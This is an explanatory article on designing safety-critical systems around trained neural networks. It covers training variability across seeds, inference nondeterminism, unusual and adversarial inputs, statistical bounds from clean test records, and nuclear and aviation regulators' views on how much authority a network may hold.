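# Designing systems around the unpredictable behaviour of neural networks

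## How a trained network differs from a programmed component

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Engineers collect example inputs, usually with the outputs they want, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the function roughly reproduces the examples, so engineers do not choose the weights by hand. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down exact rules, such as finding a person in a camera image, reading handwriting, or detecting a faulty bearing from its vibration.

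Neural networks have been used in physical equipment for decades. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a thesis for the ship-classification and certification company Lloyd's Register, lists the control of fusion plasma, a Japanese blast furnace and a microwave oven among the applications. A failure of the oven matters little, but where a failure could injure someone, the people responsible have to show in advance that the system is acceptably safe. The established ways of showing this were developed for *programmed components*, whose behaviour engineers write from a *specification*, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A *learned component* gets its behaviour from training on data. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation,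 the UK's nuclear safety regulator, explains why the established methods suit learned components badly.

### What a network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the offset. A fixed non-linear step follows. In the widely used *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, that step turns a negative sum into 0 and passes a positive sum through unchanged. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before as its inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the calculation for layer $k$ as

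$$f^{(k)} = W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad g^{(k)} = \max(0, f^{(k)}),$$

where $W^{(k)}$ is the layer's table of weights, $b^{(k)}$ its list of offsets, and $g^{(0)}$ the input itself. The last layer omits the ReLU step. Training adjusts the offsets too, and "weights" commonly covers both.

A toy network with two inputs and two neurons illustrates most of the important points. Neuron A computes $0.5x_1 - x_2 + 1$, neuron B computes $x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1$, and each result passes through ReLU. The network's output is $2A - B$. For the input (2, 1), A gives 1 and B gives 1.5, so the output is 0.5. For the input (2, 3), A's sum is −1, which ReLU changes to 0, and B gives 2.5, so the output is −2.5.

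At (2, 3), neuron A no longer contributes to the output. As long as the same neurons stay on, the output follows one linear formula, and when a neuron switches on or off, a different formula applies. A ReLU network therefore divides the possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. Two neurons allow four on-off combinations, and each additional neuron doubles that number, though some combinations may never occur. Paven warned readers to expect more than twenty weights, and networks now in ordinary use have millions.

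### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. The procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's outputs, and measures how far they lie from the wanted ones with a *loss function*, for instance the average squared error. It then works out for every weight $w$ how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

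$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch. This is *gradient descent*, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times.

A trained network has to give good answers on inputs it was never trained on. A low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee this, because the network may have fitted accidental features of those examples, which engineers call *overfitting*. Adelard gives the example of a network for finding anomalies in X-ray images that picks up the name of the hospital printed on the image, because most of the positive examples came from one place. Engineers therefore keep some data out of training and test the network on it. This reveals overfitting to individual examples, but not a fault that the training and test data share. A network that relies on the hospital's name will still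 do well on the test if the name appears in both sets of data.

Some networks keep training while in service. Adelard excludes these, arguing that someone would have to show every possible future change to be safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases. The discussion below also covers only networks whose weights engineers freeze before use.

### What engineers can show about a programmed component

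Suppose that a relief valve must open when the pressure exceeds 8 bar. A design document assigns this requirement to a module, and a line of code in that module compares the pressure with 8. *Traceability* means that a reviewer can find the code that meets a given requirement, and the requirement that explains any given piece of code. The reviewer can read the line and see whether it is right. A tester can try 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 bar and reasonably expect 3 bar and 5 bar to give the same result, because the code treats them alike. If someone finds a fault, an engineer changes the line, works out which other parts depend on it, and tests those again.

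Two stronger tools, *formal verification* and *contracts*, also require someone to have written down what the correct behaviour is. Formal verification proves mathematically that a specification holds for every input in a stated set, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. A contract states what a module assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, so that engineers can reason about a large system one module at a time.

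### Analysability

The requirements for a learned component, such as one that identifies people in an image, are hard to specify in full. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without a network. The written requirement therefore stays at a high level, and the training data serve as the detailed specification. If the data differ from what the engineers intended, for example because they include no photographs of people lying down, no document records the discrepancy. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the same gap among the obstacles to verification, describing learned functions as less driven by specification than other software and shaped more by observation of data.

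A reviewer also cannot recover the intention from the finished network. All eight numbers in the toy network contribute to the output of 0.5 at (2, 1), and none of them corresponds to a requirement. Adelard says that it is often very difficult, or meaningless, to attribute a failure to a particular part of a trained model or to particular weights.

This makes faults hard to repair. Suppose that the right answer at (2, 1) is 1.3. Raising A's first weight from 0.5 to 0.7 corrects that output, but it also moves the output at (4, 1) from 0.5, which was correct, to 2.1. The output at (2, 3) does not change, because A is still switched off there, but finding out which inputs a change leaves unaffected requires a separate analysis. In practice, engineers alter the data or the training procedure and train again rather than edit single weights, and this shifts all the weights together. Adelard considers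 the effect of such a modification impossible to predict at present for all but the simplest models. It expects the modification to introduce new errors as well as fix the original one, and concludes that the engineers must repeat all of their testing.

None of this is new. In 1996, Paven wrote that a precise functional specification was not possible at the start of a neural network project. Paven also noted that the software that runs a network is the same for every application, so everything specific to the problem is in the weights, which are considerably harder to interpret than source code. Lloyd's Register had commissioned the work because most of its usual ways of assessing software no longer covered all aspects of safety. Paven nevertheless set out to show that neural systems could be validated, provided the validation was statistical and made claims about the probability of error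 rather than about correctness. Networks have grown for thirty years since then, but the diagnosis still largely holds.

### Variability

Training a network twice on the same data with the same procedure usually produces two different functions, whereas compiling the valve program twice produces two copies that do the same thing.

The cause is chance in the training procedure. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, published in 2026, separates three sources of it by varying the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. A computer draws the random values for all three from a generator that starts from a single number, the *seed*, so changing the seed changes both the network's starting weights and the path its training takes.

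Training runs that start from different weights can produce different networks. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Gradient descent moves downhill, and a neural network's landscape has many valleys. In Paven's slightly simplified picture, most training algorithms end up in the valley nearest to where they began. Two networks in equally deep valleys have the same average error on the training data, but they can make errors on different inputs. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, while companies, whose downstream software breaks when a retrained model changes its answers without becoming more accurate, call it *churn*. As one example, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports that pairs of networks with different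 training histories, matched for accuracy, still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions.

Recording the seed helps an engineer repeat a training run, but it helps little with assessing safety, because the next correction to the data will change how training proceeds even if the seed stays the same. Evidence about a trained network applies to that particular set of weights, so an assessor who receives a retrained version has a new component to assess, even if its name hasn't changed.

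### Unusual inputs

The *operating domain* of a system is the range of conditions its designers intend it for. Adelard calls this the "operational design domain" and includes how often the different conditions occur. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the training data. Such an input can easily fall within the operating domain. For example, a vehicle may be designed to drive in heavy snow even though its training data contains none.

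Training lowers the loss on the examples and puts no direct constraint on the function anywhere else. The function tends to vary smoothly between nearby examples, but where there are no data, Paven wrote, the model "behaves freely and can do anything". The examples thin out gradually, so the two regions have no sharp boundary. Paven shows how quickly examples become sparse as inputs are added by dividing the range of each input into ten intervals. One input gives ten boxes to fill with examples, two give a hundred, and ten give ten billion. A camera image has many thousands of inputs. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most combinations of pixel values never occur in the world, but nobody can specify exactly which ones do.

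The programmer of a valve controller can write a branch that decides what happens when a reading is out of range. A plain network has no such branch and produces an answer for every input of the right size. Adelard adds that surprises are more likely on inputs that are poorly represented in the training data, for instance when another component has failed and sends bad data. Accidents and broken sensors make up a very small share of real operating data, but a plant may depend most on the component when they occur.

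A network's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its uncertainty. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, calculates its confidence in each class by raising $e$ to the power of that class's score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a confidence of 73%. Hein and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network, under a very mild condition, scaling up almost any input far enough drives the confidence in some class towards 100%. This happens because there are finitely many of the regions described above, so a straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters one and never leaves it. From then on the scores follow a single linear formula, and the gap between them grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 99.995%.

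The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values are limited. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a gentler pattern on eight datasets, where outputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was often close to the best single answer one could give without looking at the input. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depends mostly on the offsets, which do not change with the input. They also found exceptions, including *adversarial inputs*, which someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, and they do not claim to know fully when the pattern holds. For a classifier, a constant answer means spread-out, low confidence, but it can be unsafe in other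 systems. A network that steers a vehicle, for example, could output the average steering angle of its training data, whatever the road. Adelard advises against relying on a model's confidence values in operation, since there is little evidence of how they relate to the probability of being right.

### Deterministic functions with failures that look random

A neural network with frozen weights is in principle an ordinary deterministic function, though people often describe its operation as random. The same input gives the same output, as Adelard also notes. Chance enters during training. When a chatbot answers one question in two ways, it is usually because a program around the network draws each next word at random, using the probabilities the network computes.

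Safety engineers treat random and systematic failures differently. A *random* failure, such as a worn bearing or a burnt-out transistor, can't be predicted individually, but long records give a rate, and a second part offers real protection. A *systematic* failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and under ISO/IEC's definition, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove it. Software failures are systematic, and in principle the failures of a frozen network are too.

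Engineers nevertheless assign learned components a failure rate, as they would a transistor. Adelard accepts this because nobody can describe in advance the inputs on which a network will fail. The randomness lies in which input the network receives next. The failure rate therefore applies to the network with a particular mix of inputs, and it can change when that mix changes, as in winter, even if the network's weights stay the same.

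Duplication is also less effective. Two pumps that each fail independently once in a thousand demands will fail together once in a million, but two copies of one network, given the same input, always fail together. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. Training the second copy on reordered data may make it differ somewhat, but Adelard calls the effect of such changes unpredictable, and a mistake in the shared data or requirements would affect both copies.

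### A difference partly of degree

Large conventional programs can be opaque too. No one tests such a program on all its inputs, and few people who maintain one would claim to understand all of it. As Paven pointed out, conventional models of complex machinery also depend on measured data for their calibration, so there was never a sharp line between programming and training. A feed-forward network, the layered kind described above, is in one respect simpler than a conventional program, because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations on each input. In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) found it tempting to believe that, given a rigid way of specifying networks, it would be easier to prove that a network met its specification than to do the same for software.

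Engineers keep a conventional design manageable by dividing it into components that each have a purpose. Morgan and Austin found a neural network difficult to decompose into useful subcomponents. A network can therefore be hard to analyse even when a program of the same size would be easy, and adding reviewers does not help when no part has a purpose to review.

Adelard judges that, in all but the simplest applications, a learned component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. This expert judgement is based on the missing specification and the limits of testing, not on a count of failures in service. Adelard does not rule networks out of nuclear plants, but it shifts the burden of proof from the network to the surrounding system, which must tolerate the network's failures or detect them and recover.

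An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A *monitor* is a separate component that checks a network's inputs, outputs or effects while the system runs. A *fallback controller* is a simpler component, usually a verified one, that takes over when the system stops relying on the network. *Runtime assurance* means using a monitor that can override an unverified component to keep the system safe in operation.

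## Measuring how much a trained network varies and where it fails

An ordinary test score is an average over data much like the training data. It does not show how much the result depends on the random seed or how the network handles degraded inputs, and a small test set provides little evidence about rare failures. Engineers can measure all of this, within limits, before deciding how much protection the rest of the system must provide.

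### Training several copies

The standard experiment on the effect of the seed comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Engineers run the finished training procedure several times, changing only the seed, and confirm that the resulting networks score about equally on ordinary test data. They then run *stress tests* on each one, using inputs chosen to probe a behaviour the application needs. A stress test can compare subgroups of the data, such as images from different cameras, or use a data set that differs from the training data in a known way. It can also change one feature of an input, for instance by replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

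D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different networks with equally good scores on held-out data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.5 with a $D$ of 5 gives a rate of 0.3, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 10. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two pairs, so the starting point of the fitting procedure determines which one it returns. In the paper's simulation, two pairs fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

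The main experiment on neural networks used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, from scratch. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and *fine-tuned* it (continued its training) on ImageNet 30 times. One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial damage such as pixelation to the ordinary test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows the same kinds of object in varied settings. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. The four kinds of damage are at their most severe level.

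| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Some copies did clearly better than others on pixelated images after training on the same data, so the data did not determine this behaviour. Training with another seed will not fix the poor results on altered contrast, because all the copies did badly there. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the damaged images, so engineers can't find the robust copy by picking the most accurate one. Copies with equal accuracy also made different mistakes. On average,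 two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

Some of the variation between copies of a network on a small stress test is sampling noise. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set, but there were only 287 of those images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the difference in sample size could explain the result and found that unlikely (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment on skin conditions, chance could explain the variation between copies for most skin types. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and they describe that finding as exploratory.

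Later measurements mostly show the same pattern. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results for eight seeds of one ResNet-18 recipe. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on ordinary images and from 34.2% to 37.6% on the damaged images of ImageNet-C. The paper describes this variance as minimal, which is fair for its purpose because even the worst copy beat the standard network's 32.9% on damaged images. But the range is about eleven times as wide on damaged images as on ordinary ones, which matters to an engineer who will install only one copy.

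Trained copies of a network differ most on a stricter measure, the share of test images for which a verification program can prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the answer. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this share for ten small networks trained from different random seeds to read handwritten digits, stopping each at the same accuracy. The share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. For networks trained to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was up to 11.8 points for the share and 0.198 points for accuracy. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten seeds and 100 images per network, but sampling noise is far too small to explain the result for digits.

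Language models show the same effect. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that repeated training runs on the same data failed on different prompts, even when they used the same seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model with 35 billion weights using three different seeds. The share of replies missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across the three copies, but all three reasoned in Greek every time, as intended. Repeating training with different seeds can therefore also identify behaviours that training produces reliably.

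The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of test data. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten runs of fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language network, as a classifier, each with a different random seed. On one data set the accuracy was steady at 0.510 ± 0.022, but recall, the share of real positive cases that the network found, was 0.590 ± 0.256. Recall would be the more important figure for a network meant to raise an alarm. The make-up of the training data also matters. *GRAIN* (2026) found negligible differences between runs for four image networks trained on equal numbers of examples per class. The differences grew when the numbers were very unequal, most of all for a network called ViT-base. A seed experiment on balanced data may therefore be falsely reassuring.

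Fixing either the starting weights or the data order, but not both, only slightly reduces how much a network varies between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a language model's final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

Le and Cao object to choosing the copy with the best stress-test score, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune. They argue that a large gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. This objection is stronger against claims about a training method than against claims about one frozen network, since a proof about that network holds however the engineers chose it. Le and Cao also split the 100 test images into halves and compared each copy's scores on the two. The correlation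 was at least 0.97 for digits but fell as low as 0.31 for the Mars images, where a copy that did well on one half often did no better than the rest on the other. Engineers who select a copy should confirm the choice on data they did not use to make it.

Comparisons between two training methods also need to account for the seed. If the seed alone gives each method's accuracy a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference in accuracy between one network from each method has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$ points, and a larger test set does not reduce it. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated this case for medical imaging and concluded that only differences of more than about 3 points were trustworthy. They took the seed effect from studies with at most a few hundred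 test images and expect it to be smaller on larger sets.

### Differences with frozen weights

A frozen network is mathematically a deterministic function, but the computer that evaluates it rounds intermediate results. *Floating-point* arithmetic, the usual way of storing fractional numbers, keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000 because 1004 rounds down each time, whereas 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

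*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes language models' varying answers to *batching*. A server processes several users' requests together, and its arithmetic routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user gets varying answers even though the server would repeat itself exactly if it received the same set of requests. The paper disputes the common explanation that parallel processors finish their shares of a sum in a different order each time. It points out that a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication.

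To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large language model, Qwen3-235B. The sampling temperature was 0, so the program always took the most probable next *token*, a word or part of a word. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Rounding can change which token is chosen when two have almost the same score. Each answer then continues from its own earlier text, so one small difference leads to others.

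With replacement routines that keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. A batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a program that runs language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also changed answers, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

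A network that processes one sensor reading at a time on a fixed processor avoids the batching problem, but a new processor or an updated software library can still alter its results. Engineers should therefore test with the hardware, software and batch settings the system will use in service, and record them. If requests share a server, engineers can submit the same inputs under light and heavy load and count the answers that change. For a classifier, rounding can change the decision only when the top two scores are nearly equal, and engineers can count how often that happens in the test data.

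Deliberate random sampling adds another source of variation, which engineers should measure separately. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) kept the weights fixed, varied only the sampling seed across 16 values, and found that benchmark scores moved well beyond their baseline fluctuation. Testing each trained copy of a model only once cannot separate variation due to sampling from variation due to training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was a small model whose harmfulness score came out at either 0.73 or 0.82, with randomness from fine-tuning and sampling mixed together. Testing each copy several times would show how much each source contributed.

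Determinism does not make a network more accurate, but it lets engineers reproduce a failure and investigate it.

### Corrupted, shifted and adversarial inputs

Inputs in service vary by more than tiny rounding errors because of noise, dirt, weather and sometimes deliberate interference. The effect of a change depends heavily on its direction. The toy network described earlier has an output of 0.5 at the input (2, 1), and in that region its formula simplifies to $3 - 2.5x_2$. Suppose a system opens a valve when the output is positive. Raising the first input from 2 to 3 has no effect, but raising the second from 1 to just over 1.2 closes the valve.

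When a network has many inputs, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose that, within some region of inputs, the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If every pixel instead changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score moves by 1, a hundred times as far. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate these directions and construct an adversarial input, so a network that tolerates ordinary noise can still fail under a smaller, deliberate change.

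The direction of input shift that most harms a network also depends on its random seed. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found a small shift that roughly tripled the error of the network it targeted. The same shift barely affected a second network that had different random weights but the same accuracy on unshifted inputs. Two real networks may still share other errors.

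The accuracies in the table and in *Suppress and Diversify* show roughly how much ordinary corruption affects image classifiers. A ResNet-18 correctly classifies about two-thirds of ordinary photographs but little more than a third of ImageNet-C. Larger networks usually do better. BiT's accuracy under severe pixelation was nearly three times ResNet-50's, and *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests networks on generated images whose conditions change gradually, found that larger ResNets lost less accuracy. It also found that the ranking of the networks changed with the kind of corruption, so a published robustness score is a weak guide to a particular application. Engineers need to reproduce the disturbances of their own operating domain, such as a scratched lens or a frozen sensor value, and increase each one until the network fails. This gives them a list of conditions that the system must exclude,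 detect or survive. A detector of unusual inputs may catch some of them.

Deliberate changes need a different measurement, since no random sample of noise is likely to include the worst case. The usual requirement, *local robustness*, concerns one input $x$ and a largest permitted change $\varepsilon$. A network $f$ is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(f(x')) = \text{class}(f(x))$$

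for every possible altered input $x'$. Engineers can search for an $x'$ that breaks the rule or try to prove that none exists. A successful search demonstrates a weakness, but an unsuccessful one proves nothing, because a better search might succeed. A proof settles the matter for that input and that $\varepsilon$.

Le and Cao obtained such proofs for an average of 81.6% of digit images at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. A robustness percentage therefore means little without the size of the permitted change. On the Mars images, the share was 39.1% at a much smaller $\varepsilon$ of 0.0009. These percentages are lower limits on robustness, since the program had five minutes per image and may have missed some proofs. They are still low, given that the images were tiny and greyscale and the researchers kept the networks small to make verification easier.

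### What a clean test record proves

Stress tests show where a network fails but not how often it will fail in service. Estimating that requires tests drawn at random from the conditions of use. Let $p$ be the probability of failure on one such test. The network then passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% upper bound, engineers find the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

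$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record would happen less than one time in twenty.

A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A claim of at most one failure per billion hours needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand units running day and night about 340 years. If one test fails and the engineers leave the network unchanged, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the claim of one in 10,000 needs about 47,000 tests in total.

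The formula assumes independent tests. Thirty thousand consecutive frames from one drive amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The formula also assumes that the tests have the same mix of conditions as service, and even then it bounds only the average failure rate. If 1% of a vehicle's inputs involve snow, 30,000 representative tests include about 300 with snow, and passing them all bounds the failure rate in snow at only 1%. A network that failed on one snowy input in 200 and on nothing else would pass all 30,000 tests about one time in five. Engineers who need a claim about snow have to run a separate series of snow tests.

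Someone or something must also recognise every failure, which is difficult when the right answer is a matter of judgement. The test data must not have been used to train or choose the network. If engineers run ten candidates through the same 30,000 tests, and each fails on average once in 10,000 uses, the chance that at least one passes every test is about 40%, assuming that their errors are independent. Choosing that candidate and quoting the 3/n bound for it would be misleading.

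Simulation makes large numbers of tests practical, but running time still limits how many can be done. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, tested a network that uses a wing-mounted camera to keep an unmanned aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so 30,000 runs would take 1,500 hours on one simulator. Their tool reduces this time by using the results so far to choose each new test, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This finds failures efficiently, but the chosen runs are not a random sample of the conditions met in service, so engineers cannot count them towards $n$.

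Since test evidence applies only to one set of weights, retraining resets $n$ to zero. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy but disagreed on 16% of ordinary images, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the first copy is very little evidence about the second. Testing several copies gives some evidence about the training procedure, but it is weak. If ten copies all prove acceptable, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of unacceptable training runs. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight training runs of a language model, identical except for the seed, never reached normal quality. Ordinary testing exposes a failure that obvious, but it may miss one that appears only on rare inputs.

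Engineers can reduce the work of retesting by replaying recorded inputs through the new network, as long as it wasn't trained on those recordings. Replay works for a network that only labels its inputs. If the network steers a vehicle, an output that differs from the original one changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image, which the recording does not contain.

Some of these measurements are becoming part of approval for regulated uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, whose guidelines He and Schumann follow, asks applicants for evidence that training is reproducible and for quantified guarantees of performance on new data. Their runway study also shows that a network can make errors without causing the system to fail. They compared two trained networks, one with a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line and the other with substantial errors when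 it was far to the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in the complete system because the steering controller tolerated their errors.

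## Deciding what the network may control and how to enclose it

A network that makes errors can still be part of a safe system if other components keep those errors from causing harm. Before collecting training data, engineers should identify the possible harm, ask whether a simpler technology would do, decide how much the network may control, and choose the component whose correct working the safety argument will rely on.

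The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission discuss all four decisions in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper sets out principles and carries a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

### Naming the harm

Engineers should define the harm as an event in the world, such as a reactor overheating, and not as a network error, such as a misread gauge. They can then work backwards from the event to every output that might contribute to it. Some outputs contribute indirectly. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a network that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. The network has no connection to the reactor, but less maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine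 shutdowns. Each shutdown could trip the reactor, and each trip places a demand on the reactor's protection system.

Leaving the network out can also cause harm. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which operators handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. An automated system might damage the cabinet, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the system spares the operators. The designers would still have to plan how to recover from a failure. But the regulators expect that some failures would be so serious that using a network would be very hard to justify.

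### Whether a simpler technology would do

Engineering standards call for the simplest technology the application allows, because engineers can then analyse how it fails and fewer kinds of failure remain unknown. For example, a system that opens a valve at 8 bar only has to compare the measured pressure with that threshold, so it doesn't need a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) observed in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards systems built from explicit rules and knowledge.

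Engineers can also use a network to find a rule and then leave the network out of the product. ISO/IEC mention that people sometimes extract knowledge from a trained model and re-implement it as traditional software. For example, if a network for predicting bearing failures depended almost entirely on vibration at one frequency, a programmed threshold might do nearly as well, and a reviewer could read it.

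When only a network can do the task, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest pairing it with the simplest possible component that can stop its unknown failures from causing harm.

### How much authority the network gets

The regulators sort applications by how much a failure matters and how independently the network acts.

| | People decide, with the network's help | The network decides, with little or no human intervention |
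|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3 | Region 4 |

Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether there is time to check the network's output. A network that helps to plan maintenance of a safety system belongs in region 3, because an engineer can check the plan before anyone acts on it. The check must be thorough, since an error the engineer misses may stay hidden and may be repeated at several reactors that use the same network. A network that adjusts a plant's control or protection belongs in region 4, because nobody can check its output within a reasonable time. Either the network must work properly or a more robust component must handle its failures. The diagram does not measure risk. The turbine example shows how easily an application can seem to belong in the top row.

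Adding a person does not automatically move a system from region 4 to region 3. The regulators warn that operators may come to trust a system that usually works, stop monitoring it, and no longer be an effective backup. ISO/IEC add that a person can make things worse, for example when a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an automated vehicle because it seems to be driving too cautiously. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also state that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, alerts, a way to override the system, and a realistic chance to use that override.

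EASA use a finer scale with four levels of authority. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions, and a Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA also propose a test for how much evidence a software tool needs. The tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on the outputs unchecked, the amount of evidence must match the risk.

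### Which component carries the safety claim

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. This makes it hard to trust such a component with a safety function, and they conclude that the necessary integrity may have to come from the architecture, meaning the way the network and other components fit together.

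Taken literally, the statement is too strong, because the 3/n bound does put a figure on a frozen network's failure rate under representative tests. ISO/IEC similarly say that engineers cannot obtain a hard upper bound on the error rate but can calculate a statistical confidence interval for a given mix of inputs. But engineers have no way to reach the very low rates that dangerous functions need, or to keep the figure valid when conditions change. In March 2026, Adelard likewise recommended analysing the whole system before focusing on the AI component. The regulators' conclusion about architecture therefore still looks sound, though their wording about probability needs qualifying.

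Suppose a system may cause harm at most once in 10 million uses. If engineers claim no reliability for the network, they must assume that it could fail on every use, so the component that protects against its failures may fail at most once in 10 million demands. If tests support a rate of one network failure in 10,000 uses, the protective component may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. This easier target holds only while conditions in service match those in the tests. The protective component must also meet it on the occasions when the network fails, which may be difficult for the protective component too.

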